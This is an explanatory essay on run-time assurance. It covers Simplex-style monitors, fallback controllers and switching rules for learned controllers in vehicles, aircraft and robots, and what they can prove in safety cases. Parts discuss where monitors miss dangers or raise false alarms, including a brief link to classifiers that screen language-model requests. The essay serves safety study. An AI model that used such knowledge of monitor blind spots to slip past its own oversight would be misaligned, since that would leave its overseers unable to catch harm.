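# Runtime monitors and fallback controllers as evidence in AI deployment decisions

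## How a monitor and a fallback work together, and what a release decision asks of them

Run-time assurance is the engineering practice of running an unverified system with a simpler, more trusted one on standby. A monitor continually checks the unverified system, and a switch hands control to the standby when danger is near. Engineers first used this arrangement in factories and aircraft. It has since spread to road vehicles, robots and spacecraft, and since 2026 to language models whose developers pass flagged requests to a weaker model. Developers often want to cite the standby as a reason to deploy the main system, but how strong that reason is depends heavily on what exactly they take the standby as evidence of.

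Suppose a small delivery vehicle drives itself through a town. A neural network trained on recorded driving turns camera images into steering and speed commands. This is the *primary*, the capable but unverified AI system that is normally in control. A short conventional program runs alongside it, reading the vehicle's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle to calculate whether it could still stop in time. That program is the *monitor*, the component that watches inputs, actions or the state of the world and decides whether the primary may continue. When the vehicle has little room left to stop, a *switch* transfers control from the network to the *fallback*, here a routine that can only brake. Once the vehicle has stopped and the obstacle has gone, the switch may return control to the network.

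The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback could keep the system safe if it took over now. The *switching boundary*, the limit at which control must pass to the fallback, therefore has to lie inside the set of recoverable states, and engineers can sometimes prove that switching there keeps the system safe. A monitor makes a *miss* when it fails to flag a dangerous situation, and a *false alarm* when it flags a situation in which the primary would have done no harm. *Coverage* is the share of dangerous situations produced by the primary in which the monitor and fallback together prevent harm. If a car's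 brakes are worn, coverage is poor even when the monitor flags every pedestrian.

Mercedes-Benz sells a car, the CLA, with roughly this layout. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA's own account of the driver-assistance software it supplies for the car, describes an end-to-end AI driving system beside a "parallel classical safety stack". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of NVIDIA's driving software, and this evaluator appears to be the monitor and switch.

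The primary controller can be a person instead of software. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this example because the system contained no model of the pilot. It worked from the aircraft's path and the ground, and would have done the same for a distracted pilot or a faulty autopilot.

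### From factory upgrades to a general argument

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, originated in industrial control rather than AI. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted factories to be able to install better software without fear. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had clearly improved yield on a pilot line. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the whole process down.

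The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This works poorly for upgrades. If a minority of the computers run the new version, the system follows the old one whenever they disagree, even if the new one is better, but if a majority run it, a bug in the new version can control the system. Sha and colleagues instead let the versions differ, so long as each satisfied the same safety requirements. Their example is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which is a poor substitute for a pressurized cabin in most respects but keeps the passengers alive.

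A trusted safety controller could then back up an experimental one. Sha and colleagues reported that a group of three computers under their protocol could tolerate an unlimited number of application-level errors in the complex controller's software. To demonstrate the idea on a single computer, they invited audiences to rewrite the software that balanced an upright pendulum, even with bugs. The changes could improve the controller's performance but not worsen it. The guarantee is strong but covers only errors in the complex controller's software. Crenshaw (2008) points out in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, that a corrupt sensor could still have brought the pendulum down. By the end of the decade, Seto, Krogh and colleagues had applied the design to semiconductor manufacturing equipment, as they describe in *The simplex architecture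 for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

Sha (2001) then turned the engineering trick into a general argument, in an article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Should a team with a fixed budget write several different versions of a program, or put everything into one? Sha assumed that complexity breeds bugs, that the last bugs are the hardest to find, and that budgets are finite. A simple formula fits these assumptions:

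R = e^(−kCt/E)

In the model R = e^(−kCt/E), R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort that goes into it, and k is a constant. Suppose a single version that gets all the effort has R = 0.90. If the effort is instead split equally among three versions, each has R = 0.90³, or about 0.73. If the three fail independently and the system follows the majority, it works with probability 3(0.73)² − 2(0.73)³, or about 0.82, which is lower than the single version's 0.90.

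If half the budget goes to the complex program and half to a fallback that is a tenth as complex, the complex program's reliability is 0.81 and the fallback's is about 0.98. With a perfect monitor and independent failures, the pair fails only about four times in a thousand. Most of this large gain depends on the monitor being perfect. If it catches only half of the complex program's failures, the pair works about 90 per cent of the time, the same as the single program. According to Foo's slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha considered perfect tests and independent faults hard to achieve in practice.

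The argument also needs a task whose essential features can be separated from the merely desirable ones. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, uses power steering as an example. The driver must never lose control of the wheels, so there is a mechanical backup, while ease of steering is only desirable. The Boeing 777, in Foo's summary, flies with a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. Crenshaw calls the Simplex architecture "useless" where nobody can separate a minimal set of features from the desirable ones. The separation looks easy enough for the delivery vehicle (arriving on time is desirable, not hitting people is essential), but it is an assumption that a developer has to check for each new task.

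### Why it appeals to developers of learned systems

Sha's 2001 article named neural networks as candidates for the complex side of the pair, and the case for putting them there still holds. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires a developer to show that a program implements its requirements and does nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why a neural network cannot meet that standard. Engineers can normally trace code back to the requirement it serves, and they treat code that their tests never exercise as a warning sign. Nothing in a trained network's code traces back to a requirement, so neither check works.

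Direct mathematical proof is the obvious alternative, and researchers have worked on it for years. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification "an open problem". Their example of a competition task is narrow. The tool must prove that a network that classifies handwritten digits gives the same answer for one image however that image changes within a set limit. Driving safely through a town is a different sort of property, because collisions concern objects and distances, while the network receives pixels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, see two obstacles for large models, scale and specification. A faster verification tool would help with scale, but people would still need to specify what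 to prove.

Extra copies of the network don't add much assurance either, since they tend to share its faults. The 2026 paper *Synergistic Simplex* makes this point about learned components in general and gives it as a reason to pair different kinds of algorithm.

With run-time assurance, engineers can rule out collisions without proving anything about the network if they prove that the monitor, the switch and the fallback can together prevent a collision whatever commands the network issues. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof gets no harder as the primary controller, here the network, grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the primary changes. Not having to repeat the proof probably matters more to a company that retrains its driving model every few weeks. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer of this kind at the bottom of their proposed design for vehicles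 and robots that use large models.

Moving the proof from the learned component to the monitor and fallback may not always make it easier. Cofer, who argues for the approach, lists as a "potential problem" whether engineers can define a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. A program that measures the distance to a wall is clearly simpler, but one that decides whether the shape ahead is a child or a plastic bag may well need a neural network of its own, which would be hard to verify for the same reasons. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each use, so one successful design does not carry over to the next.

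### Hazards, safety cases and release decisions

Whether a monitor and a fallback justify putting a vehicle on the road is a question for safety engineering. In that field, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In 1995, Sha and colleagues defined a hazard more narrowly, as a condition that causes an incorrect transition and may end in a "mishap state", in which the physical system is damaged or someone is hurt. This definition works for a pendulum or a chemical plant, where sensors can measure the state, but much less well for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the harm happens later and sensors can't detect it.

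A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators formally introduced the practice for the nuclear industry in 1965, and it later spread to other industries, including defence, cars and healthcare. AI developers have since adopted it, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines the term in essentially the same way. A safety case applies only to its stated use, so a case for a delivery vehicle at 20 miles per hour in a dry town does not show that the same vehicle is safe on an icy motorway.

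The *release decision* is the developer's or regulator's decision to let a system be used, and on what conditions. Feakins and colleagues stress that some risk always remains after engineers have removed or reduced the hazards they can, and that a named risk owner must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. They think the evidence should come from the whole life of the system, including its design and training, and they object to developers declaring a model safe to deploy just because they tested the finished version and found nothing wrong.

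### Three claims about one switch

A developer who cites a monitor and a fallback in a safety case may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that **the switch reduces risk** compared with the same vehicle without it. If the network alone would cause 100 collisions in a million kilometres, and the braking system prevents 90 of them but causes three rear-end collisions through false alarms, 13 collisions remain and the claim holds. To support it, a developer needs a fair comparison that also counts the harm from false alarms. Cofer's demonstration at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-electronics company, is a small example of the right kind. The team deliberately trained a taxiing network on morning images only, ran it in the afternoon with and without the monitors, and showed that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Kani, by contrast,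 cites the CLA's top score from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test body. That score is evidence about the car, but it combines crash protection with driver assistance and does not isolate the parallel safety stack's contribution.

A stronger claim is that **the switch bounds risk**, meaning that it keeps the harm from a given hazard below a fixed maximum whatever the primary does. The difference shows when the developer retrains the network. If the new version would cause ten times as many collisions and the braking system still prevents 90 per cent of them, the switch reduces risk by the same proportion as before. But 100 collisions remain, as many as the original vehicle would have had without a braking system.

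To establish a ceiling, the developer has to show that the monitor flags every route to a collision in time and that the fallback works from every state in which it might receive control. The developer must also show that the assumptions behind both claims hold on real roads, or at least how often they fail. Testing the current network cannot establish a ceiling, because such tests sample only the situations that this network gets into. Hobbs and colleagues say that a properly assured mechanism guarantees safety "regardless of the chosen primary controller", but that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system departs significantly from the mathematical model, as it might when a vehicle whose model assumes dry asphalt drives over wet leaves. The ceiling also applies only to the named hazard. A vehicle that brakes at every shadow could have a proven ceiling on head-on collisions and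 still do more harm overall than one without the system, so the developer may still have to argue that the system reduces harm.

A release decision depends on the claim that **the whole system is safe enough to release**. This claim covers every serious hazard of the stated use, including those unrelated to the switch. For example, the delivery vehicle might stop on a level crossing, where braking is the wrong response, or it might block an ambulance by driving at walking pace, without hitting anything.

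The parts can also fail in combination. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, studies a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the route planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the steering component gets it there within a certain energy budget, which only that component's fallback guarantees. Even if both components have sound fallbacks, the rover can run out of power on the way back unless they switch together.

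A claim that a system is safe enough also needs a standard for acceptable risk. For the most serious failures in commercial aviation, the standard is about one per billion flight hours, but for a delivery vehicle or a language model, someone has to choose and defend one. Hobbs and colleagues, who strongly support run-time assurance, say it is no substitute for some confidence in the primary. A developer who claims a system is safe enough therefore needs everything the bound required, plus evidence about the primary, about hazards the monitor doesn't cover, and about how much remaining risk the people exposed to it should bear.

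Which of these claims can a monitor and a fallback support, and for which hazards?

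## When the fallback must take over

A developer who claims that a switch bounds risk must show that control always passes to the fallback in time. Engineers can prove this for some machines. The proof is short and depends on calculating which states are recoverable.

### The proof, step by step

Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of its distance from the obstacle and its speed. A state is recoverable if the fallback would still stop the vehicle before it reaches the obstacle.

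Hobbs and colleagues emphasize that whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback. A fallback that can swerve as well as brake may save the vehicle when braking alone would come too late. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one controller could keep the system safe, so no fallback can guarantee safety from a state outside it.

The vehicle's software works in steps, perhaps twenty a second. At each step the network outputs a command, and the monitor calculates the state that the command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the switch lets the command through; otherwise, the fallback controls the vehicle for that step.

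The proof is by induction, which means showing that something is true at the start and that each step preserves it. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state, such as parked well away from anything. Suppose its state is still recoverable at some later step. If the monitor lets the network's command through, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has just checked it. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is also recoverable, because a fallback that can keep the vehicle safe from the current state can still do so after its own first move. The vehicle is therefore in a recoverable state at every step, whatever commands the network gives, and since no recoverable state is a collision, it never hits the obstacle.

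The safety argument depends on several assumptions. For the monitor's predictions to be right, engineers need a correct model of the vehicle, the road and anything else that moves, and they need to know every delay between a measurement and its effect on the wheels. The sensors must report the true distance and speed, which is often the hardest condition to meet. The fallback must also perform as specified, because if the brakes are weaker than assumed, the vehicle can't recover from some of the states classified as recoverable. Zheng and colleagues would therefore let the primary keep control only while these assumptions hold, which for this vehicle would mean monitoring the road surface as well as the distance.

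### Where the boundary lies for a braking vehicle

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). After the monitor raises a flag, 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes bite, and the vehicle then slows by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

which comes to 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres. On ice the brakes might manage only 2 m/s², and the distance becomes 4.5 + 56.25 = 60.75 metres.

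A 27-metre boundary therefore does not guarantee a safe stop on ice. If the fallback took over there, the vehicle would still be moving at 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h, when it reached the obstacle. This would happen even though the monitor triggered at the specified distance and the fallback braked as hard as the surface allowed, because the proof behind that distance is valid only for a dry road.

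Even on a dry road, 27 metres is too short. A monitor that checks ten times a second may check just before the vehicle crosses the boundary and not again for a tenth of a second, during which the vehicle travels another 1.5 metres. That raises the distance to 28.5 metres if the speed stays constant, but the network may be accelerating. If it can add 3 m/s² until the brakes engage, the vehicle travels 6.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds between crossing the boundary and braking, reaches 16.2 m/s and needs another 26.2 metres to stop, about 32.5 metres in all. A developer who wants a bound that holds whatever the network does has to use 32.5 metres or limit how hard the network can accelerate.

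If engineers used the boundary for ice everywhere, the vehicle would brake on dry roads at more than twice the necessary distance. The designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system had to decide how early a recovery could begin without being a nuisance to pilots. Hobbs and colleagues report that in a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers used the results to choose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. They do not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

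Another option is to calculate several boundaries in advance and choose between them on the road. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this for a small wheeled robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path, as it might when delivering parcels along a pavement. How well the fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they calculated the recoverable states separately for each range of curvature. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and treats a state as recoverable only if the fallback could recover from it in every range the robot might meet before the recovery is complete. The same method would let the delivery vehicle use the short boundary on dry roads and the long one on ice. If the vehicle couldn't tell which surface it was on,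 it would have to use the long one.

### When the real machine departs from the model

The experiments by Jäger and colleagues also show how much a small mismatch between model and machine can matter. To test the switch, they reversed the primary controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, having the monitor look one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path in 4,000 runs. With the same look-ahead in a more realistic simulator, which added wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres. The real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres.

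The team then lengthened the look-ahead. At ten steps the real robot mostly stayed within its one-metre limit, and at fifteen it did so in every set-up, straying at most 0.68 metres over 70 interventions. This is good evidence that the switch reduces risk, but the team chose fifteen steps by trial and error. They hope to replace that number with a calculated margin by adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the model. Until someone does, the evidence that the real robot will stay within its limit comes only from tests with one kind of sabotage, and a different fault might need a longer look-ahead.

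Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, had a similar experience with a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor calculated every position the car could reach in the next second if the network's command stayed the same, and switched to the fallback if any of those positions touched a wall or a traffic cone. The car still collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. More than half of these came at the highest speed, and a longer look-ahead eliminated them. The team attribute the need for a longer look-ahead to the difference in friction between the simulator and the real car. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but its track had no obstacles. The networks were also in control for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average, so the record mostly reflects the fallback's driving.

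The induction proof also needs the fallback to be able to recover at the end of the next second, but the monitor in this design checked only that the car would not collide during that second. Musau and colleagues did not verify their fallback, and they acknowledge that the car could enter a state from which every path ends in a crash. The delays were not fully controlled either. The monitor ran on an ordinary Linux system and missed its deadline in up to about 2 per cent of control periods, depending on the set-up.

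### Checking a plan instead of verifying the fallback

With the classic switch, engineers have to verify the fallback, the boundary and the switching logic before the system runs. The boundary is often the difficult part, because calculating every recoverable state in advance becomes intractable for a machine with many moving parts. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and check whether it reaches a condition that engineers already know to be safe, such as a car standing still. The F-16 system simulates its recovery manoeuvre against a stored map of the terrain. Such forecasts handle changing surroundings well, but they become less accurate the further ahead they run.

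If the monitor checks each recovery as it comes up, engineers may not need to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. At each step the primary proposes a command. A second controller, which may also be unverified, extends the command into a complete plan that ends somewhere safe, for example with the car parked at the roadside. A checker then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe to the end, and the system could safely repeat the plan's last command forever, the system stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the plan it stored earlier, which has already passed.

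The proof is again by induction, this time over the stored plan. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, however badly either controller performs. Engineers still have to verify the checker and the model it uses, and supply the first plan. For a group of aircraft, that plan might be for each to fly in its own circle indefinitely.

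A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the system would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real planners sometimes miss safe plans, so a developer has to measure how often the primary loses control unnecessarily.

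In their first case study, simulated robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without colliding. The team deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the second controller produced a plan at the eleventh step in which two paths crossed. The checker rejected it, and the stored plan took all seven to safety. With twelve robots, the checker rejected ten proposals, and every robot still reached its target. No two came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. The team also tried a checker that allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by calculating all the positions the seven robots might reach. This calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

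The second study simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that other researchers had trained to imitate a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system had covered encounters between only two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while the closest distance under Black-Box Simplex was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. When four aircraft met, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly almost straight, so they came within 1,600 feet of each other, while the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart.

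Half a foot of spare distance is fine if the simulation is exact, but a gust that the checker had not allowed for would use it up. Computing time also limits how far ahead the checker can simulate. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose its commands every two seconds. A single processor checking fifteen aircraft in turn could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each one between decisions, which is short for aircraft that need nearly two minutes to cross the circle. The stored plan would keep them safe if a check ran out of time, but the primary would lose control more often.

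### Changing the command as little as possible

Both designs so far replace the primary's command completely. A *command filter* changes it only as much as safety requires, so if gentle braking is enough, the vehicle brakes gently. Engineers often build such filters from a *control barrier function*, a quantity that is positive inside the recoverable states and zero at their edge. For the delivery vehicle on a dry road, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is

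h = distance − speed² / (2 × 5)

Here h is the distance left over after allowing for an emergency stop. The filter lets h shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains. One simple rule is that h, in metres, may fall at a rate no greater than its present value per second. At 15 m/s and 37.5 metres from the obstacle, h is 15 metres and falls by 15 metres a second at constant speed, so the network may hold its speed but not increase it. At 30 metres the rule requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 22.5 metres, where h is zero, it requires the full 5 m/s².

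At each step the software solves a small optimization problem to find, among the commands that satisfy the rule, the one closest to the primary's. Hobbs and colleagues call this family of methods *active set invariance filtering*, because the filter keeps the system inside a set of safe states. Engineers have to verify in advance that every state in the set has at least one available command that satisfies the rule. This is easy for the vehicle, because full braking always satisfies the rule. For more complex machines, finding a large set with this property is the main difficulty. If engineers find one, the filter needs no separate fallback, though Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback in case the optimization fails. Mehmood and colleagues cite the same risk as an argument for their own design, which can follow its stored plan when a calculation fails.

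The sources disagree about how smoothly filters work. According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters avoid a switch's abrupt back-and-forth because the correction grows gradually. Jäger and colleagues list rapid back-and-forth, or *chattering*, as a drawback of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can repeatedly turn the safety constraint on and off. Both may well be right, since the first describes a filter working on clean signals and the second what noise can do to it. A developer would have to test the filter with the real sensors to see which applies.

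### What NASA's machine-checked proof covers

A proof on paper can contain mistakes. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, therefore wrote out the argument for the classic switch in PVS, software that checks each step of a proof. Their theorem reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions, which engineers must prove for their own machine:

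- The system starts in a safe state, and either the primary may run there or the fallback can take over.
- While the primary runs, with checks no further apart than a stated interval, the system stays safe. Whenever a check fails, the fallback can handle the state the system is in.
- From any state the fallback can handle, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The primary can remain a black box. In the team's example, a vehicle must stop short of a wall, and the proof needs only a limit on how hard the primary can accelerate. Suppose that limit is 5 m/s², the brakes are equally strong, and the vehicle starts at rest with 45 metres available. The team's formula then allows at most three seconds between checks. In that time, a vehicle under full acceleration covers 22.5 metres and reaches 15 m/s, and it needs the remaining 22.5 metres to stop. Slagel and colleagues say they discovered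 the need for such a limit while trying to complete the proof, which is a good reason to attempt one.

However, this example assumes that the brakes act instantly. With the 0.3-second delay from earlier, the vehicle would travel 4.5 metres too far, and PVS could not detect this. The published equations also give the fallback a constant deceleration with no rule for stopping at zero speed, so the modelled vehicle could stop and then reverse away from the wall. The theorem would still hold, because it concerns only the distance to the wall. PVS confirms that the conclusion follows from the equations and conditions that engineers give it, but not that those describe a real vehicle. The team explicitly leave aside the difficulties of industrial deployment.

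### Handing control back

The original NASA theorem does not specify when the primary gets control back. Slagel, White and colleagues prove a rule for this in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up on drones. The fallback may give up control only in a state in which the primary is allowed to run. One of their examples is a fixed-wing drone that follows an AI-generated route inside a circular zone. If the drone leaves the zone, the fallback turns it round and flies it towards the centre. The ring of permitted airspace outside the zone must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus twice its turning radius, or the drone could leave the permitted airspace before it had turned. A further rule helps engineers show that the primary gets control back in at least one possible course of events, but it doesn't guarantee this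 for every course.

Under the first rule alone, the drone could re-enter the zone, return to its AI system's control, fly straight out again and repeat this indefinitely. This switching is harmless in the mathematical model, because the induction proof covers every step whichever controller is acting, but on a real machine it wears out actuators and, in a car, makes the ride unpleasant. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if the fallback stays in control until a separate condition for returning control is met. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and some other systems wait for a person to hand back control.

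The condition for returning control can depend on time or position. Musau and colleagues returned control to the network only after its proposed commands had passed the check for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds. Jäger and colleagues waited until the robot was back in a small region around its path, well inside the recoverable states. Shrinking this region further to guard against chattering made no consistent difference, probably because the region was already far from the switching boundary.

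Repeated switching can also affect safety when a system has more than one fallback. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot a slower fallback that could recover from more states and a faster one that usually finished sooner, and let it switch from the slower to the faster during a recovery. With a look-ahead of ten steps, each fallback on its own kept the real robot within 0.94 metres of its path. With both available, the robot exceeded the one-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions, straying by up to 1.11 metres. The violations occurred when it switched directly to the faster fallback mid-recovery.

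## What the monitor can and cannot detect

The proof that a fallback takes over in time assumes that the monitor has the vehicle's true distance and speed. On a real road, the monitor has to estimate these from sensor data, and it often also has to determine whether the primary controller has made a mistake. The dangers it detects depend mostly on what it checks.

NASA researchers examined the options for a system that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the painted centerline and its heading error. A simple controller then steers. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) reports flight simulator tests to find where this tracker fails, and lists 28 requirements for a monitor to check while the aircraft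 taxis.

### What a monitor can watch

Some of these requirements concern the *physical state*, such as speed and position. For example, the monitor raises a flag if the aircraft is near the right edge of the runway and keeps pointing right for more than ten seconds. A check like this works whatever the cause of the danger, including a gust or a burst tyre, but it needs measurements that don't come from the primary. Several of the tracker's position checks use the network's estimate. If that estimate wrongly puts the aircraft on the centerline, those checks pass while the aircraft rolls towards the grass. He and Schumann include a navigation system such as GPS as a second source, but don't treat its readings as verified.

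A monitor can also check the primary's *proposed action* before it takes effect, as the delivery vehicle's monitor does when it calculates where each command would lead. The tracker's network outputs a position estimate instead of a steering command, so its monitor checks that the estimate stays within a set range and doesn't freeze for long or jump about. These checks catch a crashed or erratic network, but they miss a wrong estimate that stays in range and changes smoothly.

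Monitoring the primary's *inputs* can give an earlier warning. If the camera image is too dark, too blurred or otherwise unlike the training images, the monitor can raise a flag before the network makes a mistake. But the network sometimes handles unusual images correctly and makes mistakes on ordinary ones.

Finally, many networks output a *stated confidence* along with each answer. A low score can identify difficult cases, such as a faint or distant line, and using it takes almost no extra computation because the network already produces it. Its weakness is that it comes from the same network the monitor is meant to check.

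### A shadow on the runway

The tracker's developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m. In the simulator it performed well in the morning and better around noon, but after 2 p.m. it almost stopped working. By then the aircraft was casting a shadow on the runway in view of the camera, which was absent from the training images. The shadow changed the images without changing the centerline's position. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this kind of change a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

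He and Schumann's monitor handles the shadow by allowing the tracker to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. This rule is easy to verify, but the time of day is only a proxy for the shadow, which would appear at a different hour on another date or on a runway that points another way. The 2.30 p.m. limit also looks generous, since it allows half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop. An earlier study of the tracker, *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu), found satisfactory performance only until about 1 p.m.

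Dirt on the lens needed a more careful rule. In the simulations, a dark spot was harmless over much of the image but dangerous near the horizon and close to the front wheel, where the network probably finds the centerline. A monitor that flagged every spot would raise many false alarms, so He and colleagues weight each spot by the risk at its location. The map of risky locations is specific to one trained network. A second network the team tested was less accurate overall but also less sensitive to dirt.

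In both cases, the monitor can detect the problem because somebody had already found it in a simulator. Neither case shows how the monitor would perform under a condition that nobody had simulated.

### Moving the threshold

Most monitors reduce what they watch to a number and raise a flag when it crosses a threshold. He and colleagues varied how far from the centerline the aircraft could stray before a run counted as a failure. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, about half failed with 40 feet, and none failed with 50 feet. A monitor that raised a flag at 30 feet would interrupt nearly every run, including many that would have stayed on the runway, while one set at 50 feet would never act in these runs, even if 50 feet was already off the pavement. A stricter threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. The classifiers that screen requests to language models involve the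 same trade-off. To reduce both kinds of error, engineers need better information or a better way of using it.

Monitors check so often that even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks will interrupt the vehicle every 100 seconds on average. Engineers commonly have the monitor wait to see whether the problem persists. If errors in successive readings were independent, requiring three bad readings in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms and delay the response to a real problem by 0.2 seconds. In practice, successive camera images are nearly identical, so an error in one usually recurs in the next and the wait has to be longer.

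He and Schumann tolerate short lapses in the tracker's requirements for this reason. In an earlier conference version of their paper, the switch selects a different network only after the image has been blurred for ten seconds. The heading alarm in the study with Yu also waits about ten seconds when the heading is more than 10 degrees off. At the tracker's maximum taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves almost 9 metres (28 feet) sideways in that time. That is a large part of a 40-foot limit, so the switching boundary has to leave room for both the wait and the fallback's own delay.

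### How well monitors detect unfamiliar inputs

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to explain the difference between unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. A car built for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which lies outside the conditions its engineers designed it for. It might also meet a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images, or a sign that was in the training data but that the network never learned to recognize. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data may flag the first two signs, but it will miss the third because that sign resembles the training data.

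In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network on synthetic images of 22 runways to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. By their strict standard, which required the predicted outline to match the real runway closely, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

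The team then added three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing approach the engineers had specified. Another compared four statistics of each image, including brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal activity with the patterns that had accompanied its correct detections.

| Monitor | Wrong answers accepted (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejected images on which the network was wrong |
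|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Position and attitude | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image statistics | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal activity | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other and together stop about half of the wrong answers, but the monitors also reject 41 per cent of all images. The network would be wrong on about 20 per cent of images rejected at random, and it was wrong only slightly more often on those rejected by the monitors of position and image statistics. It was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20 per cent without any monitor. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the network less. Whether that makes a landing safer depends on what the fallback does with the rejected images.

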